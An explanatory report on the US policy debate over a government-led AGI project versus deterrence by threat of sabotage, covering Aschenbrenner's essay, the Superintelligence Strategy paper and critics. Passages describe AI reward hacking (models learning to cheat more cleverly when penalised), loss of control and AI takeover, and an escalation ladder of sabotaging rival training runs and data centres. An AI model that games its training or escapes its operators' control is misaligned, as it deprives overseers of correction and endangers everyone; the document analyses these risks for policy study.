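# The proposal for a US government AGI project and the case for deterrence instead

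## The dispute and the ideas it rests on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than humans at nearly all of them. Since 2024, writers on American security policy have argued about what the United States should do if companies can build such systems within a few years and the first state to have them could dominate the rest. Some propose a national AGI project, a programme that the US government leads or controls. Both supporters and critics compare it to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Others expect that rival states would sabotage any such project, and propose that the United States rely on mutual deterrence instead. Other critics think the main danger is the race itself, because it could start a war or leave nobody in control of the AI.

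### The authors and the sequence of events

Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote the fullest case for a national project. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, until the company dismissed him in April 2024 over an alleged leak, which he disputes. He then founded an investment firm that bets on AGI, and Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, warned readers that he had a stake in the matter. Mint reported in *From Nvidia to gold* that his fund later reached a peak of about $45 billion, then fell in July 2026 to 67 percent below its June high.

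The deterrence proposal comes from Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data-labelling company Scale AI. Schmidt and Wang had earlier argued for moving fast on AI. Mateusz, who wrote on the AI race for the research group Convergence Analysis, recalls that Schmidt complained in 2021 that China was "not busy stopping things because of regulation", and that Wang said in 2023 that the United States had to move fastest. Both remarks are consistent with the deterrence paper, which also recommends that the country compete hard in chips and military AI. Wang has since become Meta's chief AI officer. Common Dreams reported in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* that he warned humanity may lose control over AI systems that improve themselves.

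Aschenbrenner published his book-length essay *Situational Awareness* on June 4, 2024, according to Lawfare. Later that year Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, recommended in *Machines of Loving Grace* that a coalition of democracies seek a clear lead in AI. Also that year, a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman replied to such proposals in *The Manhattan Trap*, arguing that the race is self-defeating. In March 2025 Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum published *Against racing to AGI* later in 2025. On September 21, 2026, Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarised a strategy from the research organisation RAND under which the United States would spend money now to keep its options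 open. Eight days later Gibbons (2026) criticised the use of nuclear analogies in AI policy in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. That autumn Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) restated the case against racing for an audience of international relations scholars in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*.

### Why some people expect a short step from AGI to superintelligence

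Definitions of AGI differ. Lawfare describes Aschenbrenner's AGI as technology that can automate complex knowledge work at or above human level, while Rendall and colleagues set the bar at the level of the most competent humans. For this dispute, the exact bar matters less than whether AI can do AI research. The mathematician I. J. Good explained why in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", a phrase that now covers any rapid, self-reinforcing progress that begins once AI systems improve AI.

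Aschenbrenner quantifies Good's idea in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He starts with algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that let a developer get the same performance from less computing power. He estimates from the trend that these methods improve by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly a factor of three. Ten years at that pace gives five orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100,000, which he compares to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-4.

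In his account, a few hundred researchers at a leading company can sustain the present pace of progress. Once a system can do their job, the company can copy it, and he estimates that the chips of 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers. He assumes that a million times more effort would make progress only ten times faster. That would still fit a decade of progress into a year, so he concludes that the step from AGI to superintelligence might take less than one year. The calculation does not involve robots, since AI researchers work on computers. Forethought, a research group, calls this route a "software intelligence explosion". Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that it could go especially fast because nobody would have to wait for new hardware.

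The argument depends on the factor of ten, and Aschenbrenner has no measurement of it. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and the automated researchers would have no more chips for experiments than the humans had, which he concedes is probably the most important bottleneck. His answer relies partly on anecdotes. Some human researchers get ten times as much out of the same computing power as others do, and colleagues told him that avoiding bugs and choosing experiments well would save a factor of three to ten on most projects. He also concedes that the last tenth of a researcher's job may be hard to automate, and his best guess is that this would delay the tenfold speed-up to 2028. The objection he finds most compelling comes from his friend James Bradbury, who asked why the tens of thousands of academics already working on machine learning do not contribute more to progress at the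 leading companies. If extra researchers help so little now, adding a hundred million automated ones might also help little.

Aschenbrenner still holds the general view. According to Mint, he predicted in a November 2026 letter to investors that 2027 could bring three years' worth of progress in twelve months. That threefold speed-up is much smaller than the explosion described in his essay, though the essay allowed for a slower start.

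Other experts have been more cautious about dates than about the mechanism. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined estimate was a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. More than half of the respondents saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of that point. Estimates of the arrival date have since moved earlier. Rendall and colleagues also cite sceptics, who accept that AI may produce brilliant ideas but doubt that the ideas would take effect so quickly, because somebody still has to procure, manufacture and install what the machines design. The same doubt applies to military power, since a missile defence has to be built before it can protect anyone.

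Speed also makes loss of control more likely, meaning that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in a way they cannot stop or correct. During an intelligence explosion, the people in charge would have to check systems too advanced for them to understand, which new versions would replace within months. Paul Christiano, a co-inventor of the training method behind ChatGPT and a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, explained the technical side of this concern in lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). He argues that developers train models to obtain high scores, and that when they penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He thinks the chance of an AI takeover is roughly even if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. This is his personal judgement, and he hopes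 that people will act with more care.

### Decisive advantage, deterrence and preventive attack

The race has high stakes because the winner could gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage. He coined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a lead in technology and other assets large enough to let its holder "achieve complete world domination". The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

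Few advocates of racing use Bostrom's term. Amodei writes of "robust military superiority" and Aschenbrenner of a "decisive economic and military advantage", but Mateusz argues that they mean much the same thing. Equating the terms makes clear how large an advantage the advocates need. Mateusz points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, yet failed to impose its will in any of them. China is a far stronger rival than any of those opponents. He also draws a distinction that discussions of AI often miss, that an AI system could be powerful enough to wreck a civilisation without being a tool that one government could reliably use to rule the others. AI could therefore become dangerous before it gives any government a decisive advantage, or without ever doing so.

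Nuclear weapons make the standard even harder to meet. Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), each side can destroy the other even after being struck first. This depends on weapons that survive the first strike, especially submarines and mobile launchers that an attacker cannot find. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore distinguish two levels of AI advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrent stays intact, for example with a cyberweapon that destroys critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance as well, perhaps because AI had located the submarines and launchers or made a missile defence work. Only the monopoly clearly meets Bostrom's definition. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could achieve a strategic monopoly, because the defender can take countermeasures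 too.

Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the nuclear term "mutual assured destruction" (MAD) to name their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which rivals sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, or are expected to. Under MAIM, a state threatens its rival's AI project, whereas under MAD it threatens the rival's whole society. A nuclear power retaliates after an attack, but a state that wants to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly has to act before the monopoly exists.

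The distinction between preemptive and preventive attack is therefore important. A state attacks preemptively when it believes that an enemy attack is imminent, for example because it sees enemy bombers fuelling on the runway. A preventive attack aims to stop a future threat from developing, even if no attack is in sight. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered a preventive attack in the early 1960s to cripple China's nuclear programme. Writers on AI do not always distinguish the two terms. Mateusz, for instance, imagines China launching a "pre-emptive" strike because it expects the United States to be close to building decisive AI, but such a strike would usually be called preventive. A preventive attacker has to forecast what its rival is about to build and what the rival would do with it. Both forecasts are hard to make for AI. Rendall and colleagues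 observe that planes and missiles can at least be counted, while estimates of what an AI system can do are imprecise and often wrong.

### How rivals can steal or sabotage an AI project

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts until the model performs well. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, but copying the file does not, and a thief with the file and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training. In *lock down the labs*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner asks readers to imagine that the Nazis had gotten an exact copy of every bomb made at Los Alamos. He worries most about the theft of an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion. China could then start its own explosion, even from far behind, and the American lead would vanish.

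Knowledge of how to build a model is a separate target from the model's weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), explains why this knowledge is harder to protect. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its methods are in its code, documents, messages and employees' memories, and a valuable idea can be short enough to pass on in conversation. The study identifies 44 ways such ideas could get out. The experts consulted for it rated human spying and careless staff as highly feasible routes for every class of adversary, including amateurs. The loss can be large, because better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is a nearly threefold gain each year, roughly in line with the trend in Aschenbrenner's calculation.

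Aschenbrenner thinks companies could keep these secrets, since perhaps only dozens of people at each one need the crucial details of a given breakthrough. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also call the problem tractable. They find that basic protections cost little, but that the top two of their five security levels would probably change how a company works. Those levels involve isolated facilities, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel, and some of these measures may be impossible without the government's help. They leave open whether the added security would justify these measures. Aschenbrenner thinks it plainly would, and the need for such security is one reason he wants a government project.

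A rival that cannot steal a model may still be able to sabotage it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe options ranging from covert operations that degrade a training run (the long computation that produces the model's weights) to physical attacks on the data centres where it takes place. Unlike a thief, who wants the leader's project to succeed and hopes to share in the result, a saboteur wants the project to fail.

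### Three questions for the evidence

The dispute involves three questions. The first is whether a lead in AGI is worth having, which depends on whether AGI would quickly yield superintelligence, whether superintelligence would yield a decisive strategic advantage, and how long the leader could prevent others from stealing or copying the technology. The second is whether rivals would allow the lead. They might steal the technology, sabotage the project, attack preventively or race in turn, and their choice will depend on how well they can see what the leader is doing. The third is whether a race can be run safely, given that each side has a reason to skip precautions that slow it down.

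The answers depend on one another. The more decisive the prize, the stronger a rival's reason to prevent anyone from winning it, and Katzke and Futerman argue against racing from the same assumptions that make the race attractive. Security and safety also affect each other. Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for making superintelligence safe and that a lead of one or two months would leave none. On his account, a successful theft could therefore take away the time the United States might have used to proceed carefully.

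## The case for a government AGI project

Aschenbrenner believes that a secure lead would protect the United States both from China and from its own haste, and that no private company can secure one. He makes this case mainly in two chapters of *Situational Awareness*. *The Free World Must Prevail* explains why the country has to be ahead, and *The Project* explains why the government would have to be in charge. He does not number his steps, but the argument runs as follows:

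1. AI developers will plausibly reach AGI by about 2027.
2. AGI will automate AI research, and superintelligence will follow within about a year.
3. A lead of a year or two in superintelligence, and perhaps of only a few months, will give its holder a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power.
4. China can compete for that lead.
5. AI companies cannot stop China from stealing their methods and models.
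6. Superintelligence is dangerous to build, and only a country with a comfortable lead can afford to slow down for safety.

Conclusion: the US government has to lead a single secure effort, together with allied democracies.

The six premises show at most that the United States needs a secure lead. A reader could accept all of them and still prefer well-guarded companies under strict regulation. Aschenbrenner thinks regulation would suit a technology that developed more slowly. He expects that during an intelligence explosion, the people in charge will have to make life-or-death decisions from ambiguous data while the situation changes every week. He compares this to fighting a war and does not think startups or regulators are equipped for it.

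### Why he thinks the United States needs a lead

In *SITUATIONAL AWARENESS*, a short summary of the series, Aschenbrenner extrapolates from past progress and calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He judges that OpenAI's models went from the level of a preschooler (GPT-2) to that of a smart high-school student (GPT-4) in four years. Growth in training compute and better algorithms contribute about equally to a roughly tenfold yearly increase in effective computing power. He also includes gains from "unhobbling", his word for changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as giving it tools. He expects these gains together to produce another jump of the same size by 2027.

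He gave more detail to his friend, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview released with the essay in June 2024. His best guess was that true AGI would need a training cluster drawing 10 gigawatts, about a thousand times as much as GPT-4's, and that companies would have one by 2028. He thought the most important skill models lacked was thinking at length. GPT-4 could reason usefully for a few hundred tokens (word fragments), which he compared to three minutes of human thought. A model that could reason coherently for millions of tokens could put the equivalent of months of human thought into one problem. He guessed that developers would need six months to three years to make this work.

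Aschenbrenner supports the military premise with the example of the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition had no clear advantage in numbers. An attacker would normally need three to five times as many troops to defeat a dug-in army, but the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, it lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes the result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, which included guided weapons, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that could see through dust storms. He then argues that billions of automated scientists could do a century of military research in less than ten years. At that rate, a lead of two or three years in superintelligence would give about as much military advantage as the coalition's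 technological lead gave it over Iraq.

The coalition, however, fought with weapons it already had in large numbers. Aschenbrenner's answer is an industrial explosion, in which robots build factories that produce more robots, the economy grows by tens of percent a year, and the leading country makes missile interceptors by the million. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. He suggests that, against a nuclear power, better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, and swarms of mouse-sized drones could sabotage the weapons on the ground. He offers these as possibilities, doesn't estimate their cost or timing, and concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow progress. In the interview he described the more modest aim of maintaining mutually assured destruction with Russia, China and North Korea. That would preserve the nuclear balance that he expects,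 in the essay, superintelligence to overturn.

Aschenbrenner thought too many people had dismissed China because of American export controls on chips. China could already make 7-nanometre chips, the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and he estimated that it paid two to three times as much as American buyers for the same performance. He thought it could afford this, since processors are only part of the cost of a data centre. He expected electricity to matter more, because the largest cluster he foresaw would need 100 gigawatts, and in ten years China had built roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total.

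Aschenbrenner expected Western companies to keep better algorithms, an advantage equivalent to having a cluster ten or even a hundred times larger, so his premise about China depends heavily on his premise about theft. Some people doubt that stolen algorithms would be enough, because much of the skill in training large models exists only in the heads of experienced engineers. Aschenbrenner replies that Chinese engineers already have this skill, and that someone could explain the missing methods to them in a one-hour call. He thinks the threat of theft alone would require a government project, because no company could resist a determined Chinese effort without extensive help from US intelligence agencies. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to set up and secure such a programme, asserts that China has almost certainly already penetrated every leading American AI laboratory.

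The safety premise depends on how the leader uses its lead. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to be able to use part of its lead for safety, for example by pausing for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion or moving much of its computing power from building better models to controlling them.

He thinks an international treaty meant to provide the same breathing space would collapse. The Cold War arms control agreements of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so a side that cheated and built more would still have faced destruction. If both had agreed to have none, a side that secretly built a few could have dominated the other. He believes an agreement to stop short of superintelligence would resemble an agreement to have none, because a few months of secret work could bring a decisive advantage. This argument assumes that a few months' lead would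 be militarily decisive, and a treaty would be easier to keep if it were not. It also assumes that neither side could detect the cheating in time, although he expects the work to require clusters that use as much power as a large country.

### What he predicts

Aschenbrenner predicts that the government will act late and then suddenly, as it did in March 2020. Almost nobody in authority took Covid-19 seriously in the first weeks of the pandemic, but within a few more weeks Congress had appropriated trillions of dollars. The Manhattan Project also started slowly. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the bomb in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi then waited months for a $6,000 grant, and the full effort began only in December 1941.

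He expects AI to follow the same course. First there would be a scare, such as an AI system helping a novice make a biological weapon, an AI system breaking into critical systems by itself, or investigators discovering Chinese spies in the leading laboratories. Around 2026 or 2027, officials would begin to ask whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for AGI, and by 2027 or 2028 there would be one. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and builders would put up a trillion-dollar cluster in record time. He expects the intelligence explosion to be under way by 2028 or 2029 and superintelligence by 2030.

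The government would not necessarily own the laboratories. Aschenbrenner thinks the arrangement might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or be a joint venture between the laboratories, the large cloud companies and the government. He predicts that the companies will agree to merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). He also notes that private companies would have a larger role than in any nuclear weapons programme, since they may make parts for a nuclear weapon but may never possess a complete one.

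### What he recommends

He would like the government to begin a couple of years before the intelligence explosion, so that it has time to improve security and build a working organisation. He also wants the chain of command to run through elected government. A company with superintelligence could overthrow the US government, he argues, and its chief executive might not need the staff's cooperation, because AI would by then do most of their work. He thinks the project should not be kept secret from Congress, as the Manhattan Project was, and suggests that the Senate confirm its senior officials.

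His model for the alliance is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, under which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. He would bring in Britain because Google DeepMind is based there, Japan and South Korea for their place in the chip supply chain, and NATO members for their industry. Other countries, including dictatorships, would get an offer like the one in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. If they gave up their own superintelligence projects and accepted limits on dangerous uses, they would receive the civilian benefits of superintelligence and a promise that the coalition would not attack them with it. China would get its offer, including a guarantee of non-interference in its affairs, once it was clear that the United States would win. Private companies could return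 to civilian work after the most dangerous period, much as Boeing used what it had learned from military bombers to build the 707 airliner.

Patel objected that the government could abuse this power as easily as a company could. He said the point of beating China was to stop a top-down authoritarian system from winning, and that a state with sole control of superintelligence would resemble one. He also asked why anyone who distrusted a company's chief executive should trust whichever president was in office. Aschenbrenner answered that American courts, laws and elections had survived more than 200 years of upheaval, while the special governance structures of AI laboratories had failed their first test. He said the army could already kill every civilian in the country, but institutions prevented it. He would also program the AI systems to follow the Constitution, just as soldiers must refuse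 unlawful orders.

This is the weakest part of the case for government control. As Patel pointed out, American institutions have come close to breaking several times, and that was when a would-be dictator still needed many people to cooperate. Aschenbrenner himself argues that a robotic army would free a dictator in China from the threat of coups and popular revolts, but an American president with the same army would need just as few people. Training AI systems to refuse illegal orders might help, but this assumes that the project can reliably control its systems, which Aschenbrenner describes as an unsolved problem.

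### Where prediction and recommendation mix

Aschenbrenner writes that his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive", and he says in a heading that the project is inevitable but not certain to be good. He told Patel that he had very mixed feelings about whether it would be good. He still makes many recommendations. He writes that the United States "must win", calls the project the only sane option and ends by telling colleagues that it will be their duty to join. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in *The New Atlantis*, describes his position more accurately than he does when it says that he "both calls for and expects" a new Manhattan Project.

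The prediction also has a loose and a strict version. In the loose version, the national security agencies become heavily involved "in one form or another", and contracts and security rules might be enough to confirm it. In the strict version, laboratories merge into one, Congress provides trillions of dollars and democracies form a coalition. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog post that checks the forecasts one by one, Dubach found that none of these three things had happened by May 21, 2026, though the deadline of 2027 or 2028 had not yet passed. Evidence for the loose version only weakly supports the essay's plan, because a government can be involved in AI in many ways without building anything.

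### Amodei's coalition without a project

Amodei, who had also worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. Most of it concerns the good that AI could do. Losey (2024), in *Dario Amodei's Essay on AI, 'Machines of Loving Grace'*, welcomed Amodei's hope that AI might compress a century of medical progress into a decade. But the essay also proposes a strategy for international politics, which Amodei calls an "entente". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits with countries that supported it. Eventually even its rivals would be better off accepting this offer than competing.

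This is close to Aschenbrenner's plan for the alliance and for everyone outside it, but Amodei does not ask for a government project. He agrees that a lead is needed but leaves the development of AI to the companies, and he does not propose that the government merge them or take command of them. He also runs one of the companies that a national project would absorb, which gives him an interest in their independence. In a later essay on policy, he observes that Congress can take several years to act, and that in the same time AI can go from "an amusing toy" to a "full country of geniuses". This is a reason to expect trouble for a project that needs funding from Congress.

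The strategy also has critics. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, argues that it harms American national security regardless of its ethics, and reports that some supporters privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China". The magazine *Current Affairs* objects to Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, and to his readiness to give the technology to the American military under the current president. Patel had raised a similar worry about Aschenbrenner's project. The worry still applies to a coalition that leaves the companies independent if those companies supply the armed forces.

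### How the forecast of AGI by 2027 has fared

In *AI Timelines and National Security*, published two months after the essay, Trent Kannegieter (2024) questioned the essay's date for AGI without claiming that AGI is impossible. He thought that even a ten-year delay would change which policies make sense, because it would give researchers time to work on safety and governments time to build trust. Leaders who believe that the decisive moment is three years away can justify almost anything, including nationalising laboratories and excluding foreign researchers, and he thought such measures could hold back the research that would make AI safe.

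Kannegieter argued that language models could not reason and only matched patterns in their training data. As evidence he cited the Abstract Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles designed to test general reasoning without language. The best model scored 43 percent in July 2024, while people averaged 84 percent. That evidence is now out of date. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a score of 97.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on the original version. The foundation has since made a harder, interactive version whose puzzles people can all solve. Results on this version depend heavily on the software around the model. In September 2026 the foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on it under standard conditions and 99.9 percent with memory-management features designed by OpenAI.

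He also expected developers to run short of good training data, citing one forecast that they would exhaust high-quality public text by about 2028. Aschenbrenner's answer was that models could learn as students do, by attempting problems repeatedly until something works. Kannegieter described this as faith that somebody would find a solution. Later in 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by trial and error to reason at length before answering, and other developers soon released similar models. Aschenbrenner had guessed that this would take six months to three years, so his forecast on this point was good, though perhaps a little slow.

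Kannegieter's worry about reliability has held up better. Aschenbrenner mentions hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact, once in 165 pages. An automated researcher that occasionally invents a result will build later work on it. If it gets each step right 99 percent of the time, it will complete a hundred dependent steps without an error only about 37 percent of the time. Models can find and fix some of their own mistakes, which improves these odds, but people still have to find the rest.

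The forecast was about systems that can do an AI researcher's whole job, and progress towards that is substantial but incomplete. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in January that AI was doing 90 percent of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its own AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that AI wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. Programming is only part of research, and these figures do not measure how much of the thinking programmers still do. Dubach concluded that most of the essay's forecasts about technology and infrastructure had come true, had gained support or were on track. AGI by the end of 2027 is therefore much easier to believe than when Kannegieter wrote, though nobody has yet shown that AI can run AI research without people.

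If AGI arrived later, say in 2035, the case for a crash programme would weaken more than the case for government control, because a superintelligence would be no less dangerous in private hands. The case for government control depends more on how quickly superintelligence follows AGI. Patel thought Aschenbrenner might be right if it followed within a year, but preferred private companies if the transition was slower. Because nationalisation is hard to reverse, he wanted to wait for evidence of how fast the transition would be. Aschenbrenner replied that he did not expect nationalisation before the situation was clear, and that the more likely mistake was to act too late.

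Kannegieter also thought that Aschenbrenner's financial stake called for close scrutiny. Aschenbrenner had been open about it. He told Patel that the fund would do badly if AGI did not arrive before the end of the decade, and he named its first backers, including Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe. Fortune (2025) put the fund at $1.5 billion that October. When Patel asked why someone who expected AGI would start an investment firm, he answered that there was a lot of money to be made, capital would matter after AGI, and independence would let him speak more freely than people inside the laboratories. He also said that the fund had to judge the timing of nationalisation correctly. If it did, he stood to profit from the takeover he was urging. This is a reason to check his forecasts independently, but it does not show that they are wrong.

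### Whether the essay helps create the race

*Against Aschenbrenner* (Deogin, 2024), posted on the EA Forum in July 2024, makes a different objection, which is that the essay helps to bring about the race it describes. It uses securitisation theory, which the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in 1998. On this theory, an issue becomes a matter of security when somebody with authority declares it a threat to survival and the audience accepts the claim. Extraordinary measures then become acceptable. Deogin gives the example of a power station whose smoke kills ten people a year in the country next door. Nobody would expect that country to bomb the power station, but if the country with the power station fired a missile that killed five people, bombing the launch site would seem a normal response.

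Deogin then draws on a 2023 doctoral thesis by Nathan Sears, who studied ten attempts to make states treat something as a threat to all humanity, including nuclear weapons, biological weapons, the ozone hole and climate change. Sears found that the attempts failed where the great powers came to see the issue mainly in terms of their own national security. After 1945, for example, both superpowers feared losing an arms race more than they feared the bomb, and plans for international control of atomic energy failed. Other attempts, such as the one on the ozone hole, at least partly succeeded. Deogin places *Situational Awareness* firmly among the national security arguments, and counts 31 uses of "national security" in it and six of "humanity".

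The history does not show whether talk of national survival causes states to refuse to cooperate. States that already distrust each other are more likely to do both, so the talk may be a result of the rivalry. The ozone hole was also an easier problem, because no country could gain military dominance by damaging the ozone layer.

Deogin has a stronger argument about the lead itself. A lead gives a country time for safety work only if its leaders believe they have one and are willing to let it shrink. Aschenbrenner's plan needs the government to treat AI as a contest for national survival, because otherwise it will not pay for the project, and later to slow down voluntarily because it is far enough ahead. Governments have found slowing down difficult. The United States carried on with the Manhattan Project after the German bomb programme had failed, and in the late 1950s it raced to close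 a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist.

Aschenbrenner had anticipated part of the criticism. In June, Patel asked him why he had risked alerting China by publishing. He called it a tough trade-off, but thought that people already took AGI seriously and that a government project would need broad support from both American parties. He hoped that more people would read the essay in the United States than in China. In defending publication, he conceded that the essay might change how China behaves, but he did not address the objection that calling AI a contest for survival makes cooperation harder.

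*America's Superintelligence Project* credits his "influential manifesto" with bringing the idea of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence into the mainstream, which supports Deogin's claim that the essay mattered. But its influence on the debate did not produce a merged national laboratory. Deogin also expected AGI to take much longer without a government mobilisation, because only a state could afford the cost. This now looks doubtful, since private companies paid for the building boom without trillions from Congress.

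The most serious difficulty Deogin raises is the risk of war. If superintelligence can disarm a nuclear power, China has a strong reason to attack before the United States completes it. A project with hundreds of researchers and a trillion-dollar cluster would be hard to hide. China might not understand what the project meant, but then it would probably not be racing hard either, and the United States would have less need to hurry. Aschenbrenner writes that the incentives for a first strike would be "tremendous", at least initially, and his offer to China is partly meant to prevent a last desperate act of sabotage. But he would make the offer only once American victory was clear, and by then the temptation to attack would have been growing for months or years.

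Patel asked Aschenbrenner why China would not invade Taiwan or blow up an American data centre. Aschenbrenner answered that the United States would probably have to threaten nuclear retaliation to protect its data centres, and that China might still destroy one without leaving proof of who had done it. Patel mentioned Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Aschenbrenner agreed, and added that the United States should be working on a Stuxnet for the Chinese project.

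## The case for deterrence by threat of sabotage

Aschenbrenner treats Chinese sabotage as a danger that an American project would have to survive. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think sabotage would probably defeat the project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argue that the threat of sabotage could be a source of stability, because no great power has a good reason to bid for superintelligence if it expects its rivals to wreck the attempt.

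In *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), a podcast from the month of the paper's release, Hendrycks discussed the paper's timing. He said that models were improving quickly at work that takes long reasoning, such as software engineering, and that China had greatly narrowed the United States' lead. To him, a plan to race ahead and then tell other countries what to do seemed fragile without a large lead.

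### Why the authors expect a Manhattan Project to end badly

Hendrycks and colleagues mainly argue against the congressional commission's proposal for a programme to acquire AGI, but the version they describe is more ambitious. In it, the government uses its emergency powers over industry to send AI chips to a compound in the desert, where top researchers try to build superintelligence and give the United States a monopoly on power. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a large share of those researchers would have to be Chinese nationals.

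The paper presents the possible results as a tree. At the first fork, China either sabotages the project or leaves it alone. Sabotage leads to escalation between the two countries. If China leaves the project alone, one country outpaces the other. The leader then starts an intelligence explosion, which the paper calls an "intelligence recursion", and either keeps or loses control of it. Losing control leads to "omnicide", the death of everyone, whichever country was ahead.

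If the leader keeps control, the last question is whether it gains a superweapon, meaning a technology that could defeat nuclear deterrence. A superweapon would let the leader, whether China or the United States, crush the other. In the scenario where the United States wins the race and keeps control but gains no superweapon, the balance of power hardly changes, but Beijing still condemns the attempt as a severe escalation.

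The United States gets what it wanted on only one path through the tree, which requires a good result at all four forks. The paper assigns no probabilities to the branches, so the figures here are only illustrative. With a 70 percent chance of a good result at each fork, the United States would succeed about 24 percent of the time, and escalation would be the most common outcome. With a 90 percent chance at each, it would succeed about two-thirds of the time. The tree therefore does not prove the paper's claim that "extreme escalation" is the typical outcome. That claim depends mostly on the paper's confident prediction that China would act at the first fork.

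They are confident of this for two reasons. First, nobody could hide the project. Hendrycks said in the podcast that satellites would see a trillion-dollar data centre in the desert, and that people would notice if several hundred leading researchers disappeared. Second, doing nothing would be a terrible choice for China, which would have to accept either permanent inferiority or a serious risk that everyone dies. Both reasons assume that Chinese leaders would take superintelligence seriously.

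### How the threat is meant to work

A rival has reason to fear the project whether it goes well or badly. *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, a summary from Hendrycks's own organisation, the Center for AI Safety, argues that a state that keeps control of its superintelligence can undermine its rivals' security, and that a superintelligence outside its builder's control can undermine the security of every state, including the builder's.

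Hendrycks said in the podcast that the three most-cited AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, all thought that people might lose control of an intelligence explosion. The US could not calm its rivals by promising to be careful, because Beijing would also fear a superintelligence that reliably obeyed Washington.

Some dangerous abilities would not provoke sabotage. An AI system with expert knowledge of viruses would help terrorists far more than it would help a superpower, so Hendrycks expects the great powers to cooperate in keeping such systems out of the wrong hands. He expects them to threaten sabotage over systems that could undermine nuclear deterrence. Automated AI research belongs in this second group because it could lead to all such systems. Hendrycks and his coauthors prefer to watch for specific abilities like these and consider AGI a poor threshold,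 since a system might threaten national security and still be unable to fold clothes.

*Superintelligence Strategy* arranges a rival's possible responses on an escalation ladder. The lowest rung is espionage against an AI developer's staff, messages and buildings. Next comes covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers interfere with a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. Above that are open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and then physical attacks on the same targets. At the top are wider hostilities, such as attacks on many data centres at once or threats against targets unrelated to AI. The paper argues that physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, since a rival could stop the work without them.

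They also argue that defending a project would cost far more than attacking it. Nobody can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. They estimate that building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling the chips there would be difficult, and adding more later would be harder still. An underground site would not keep out hackers or disloyal employees, and a rival would have years to sabotage it before it began operating.

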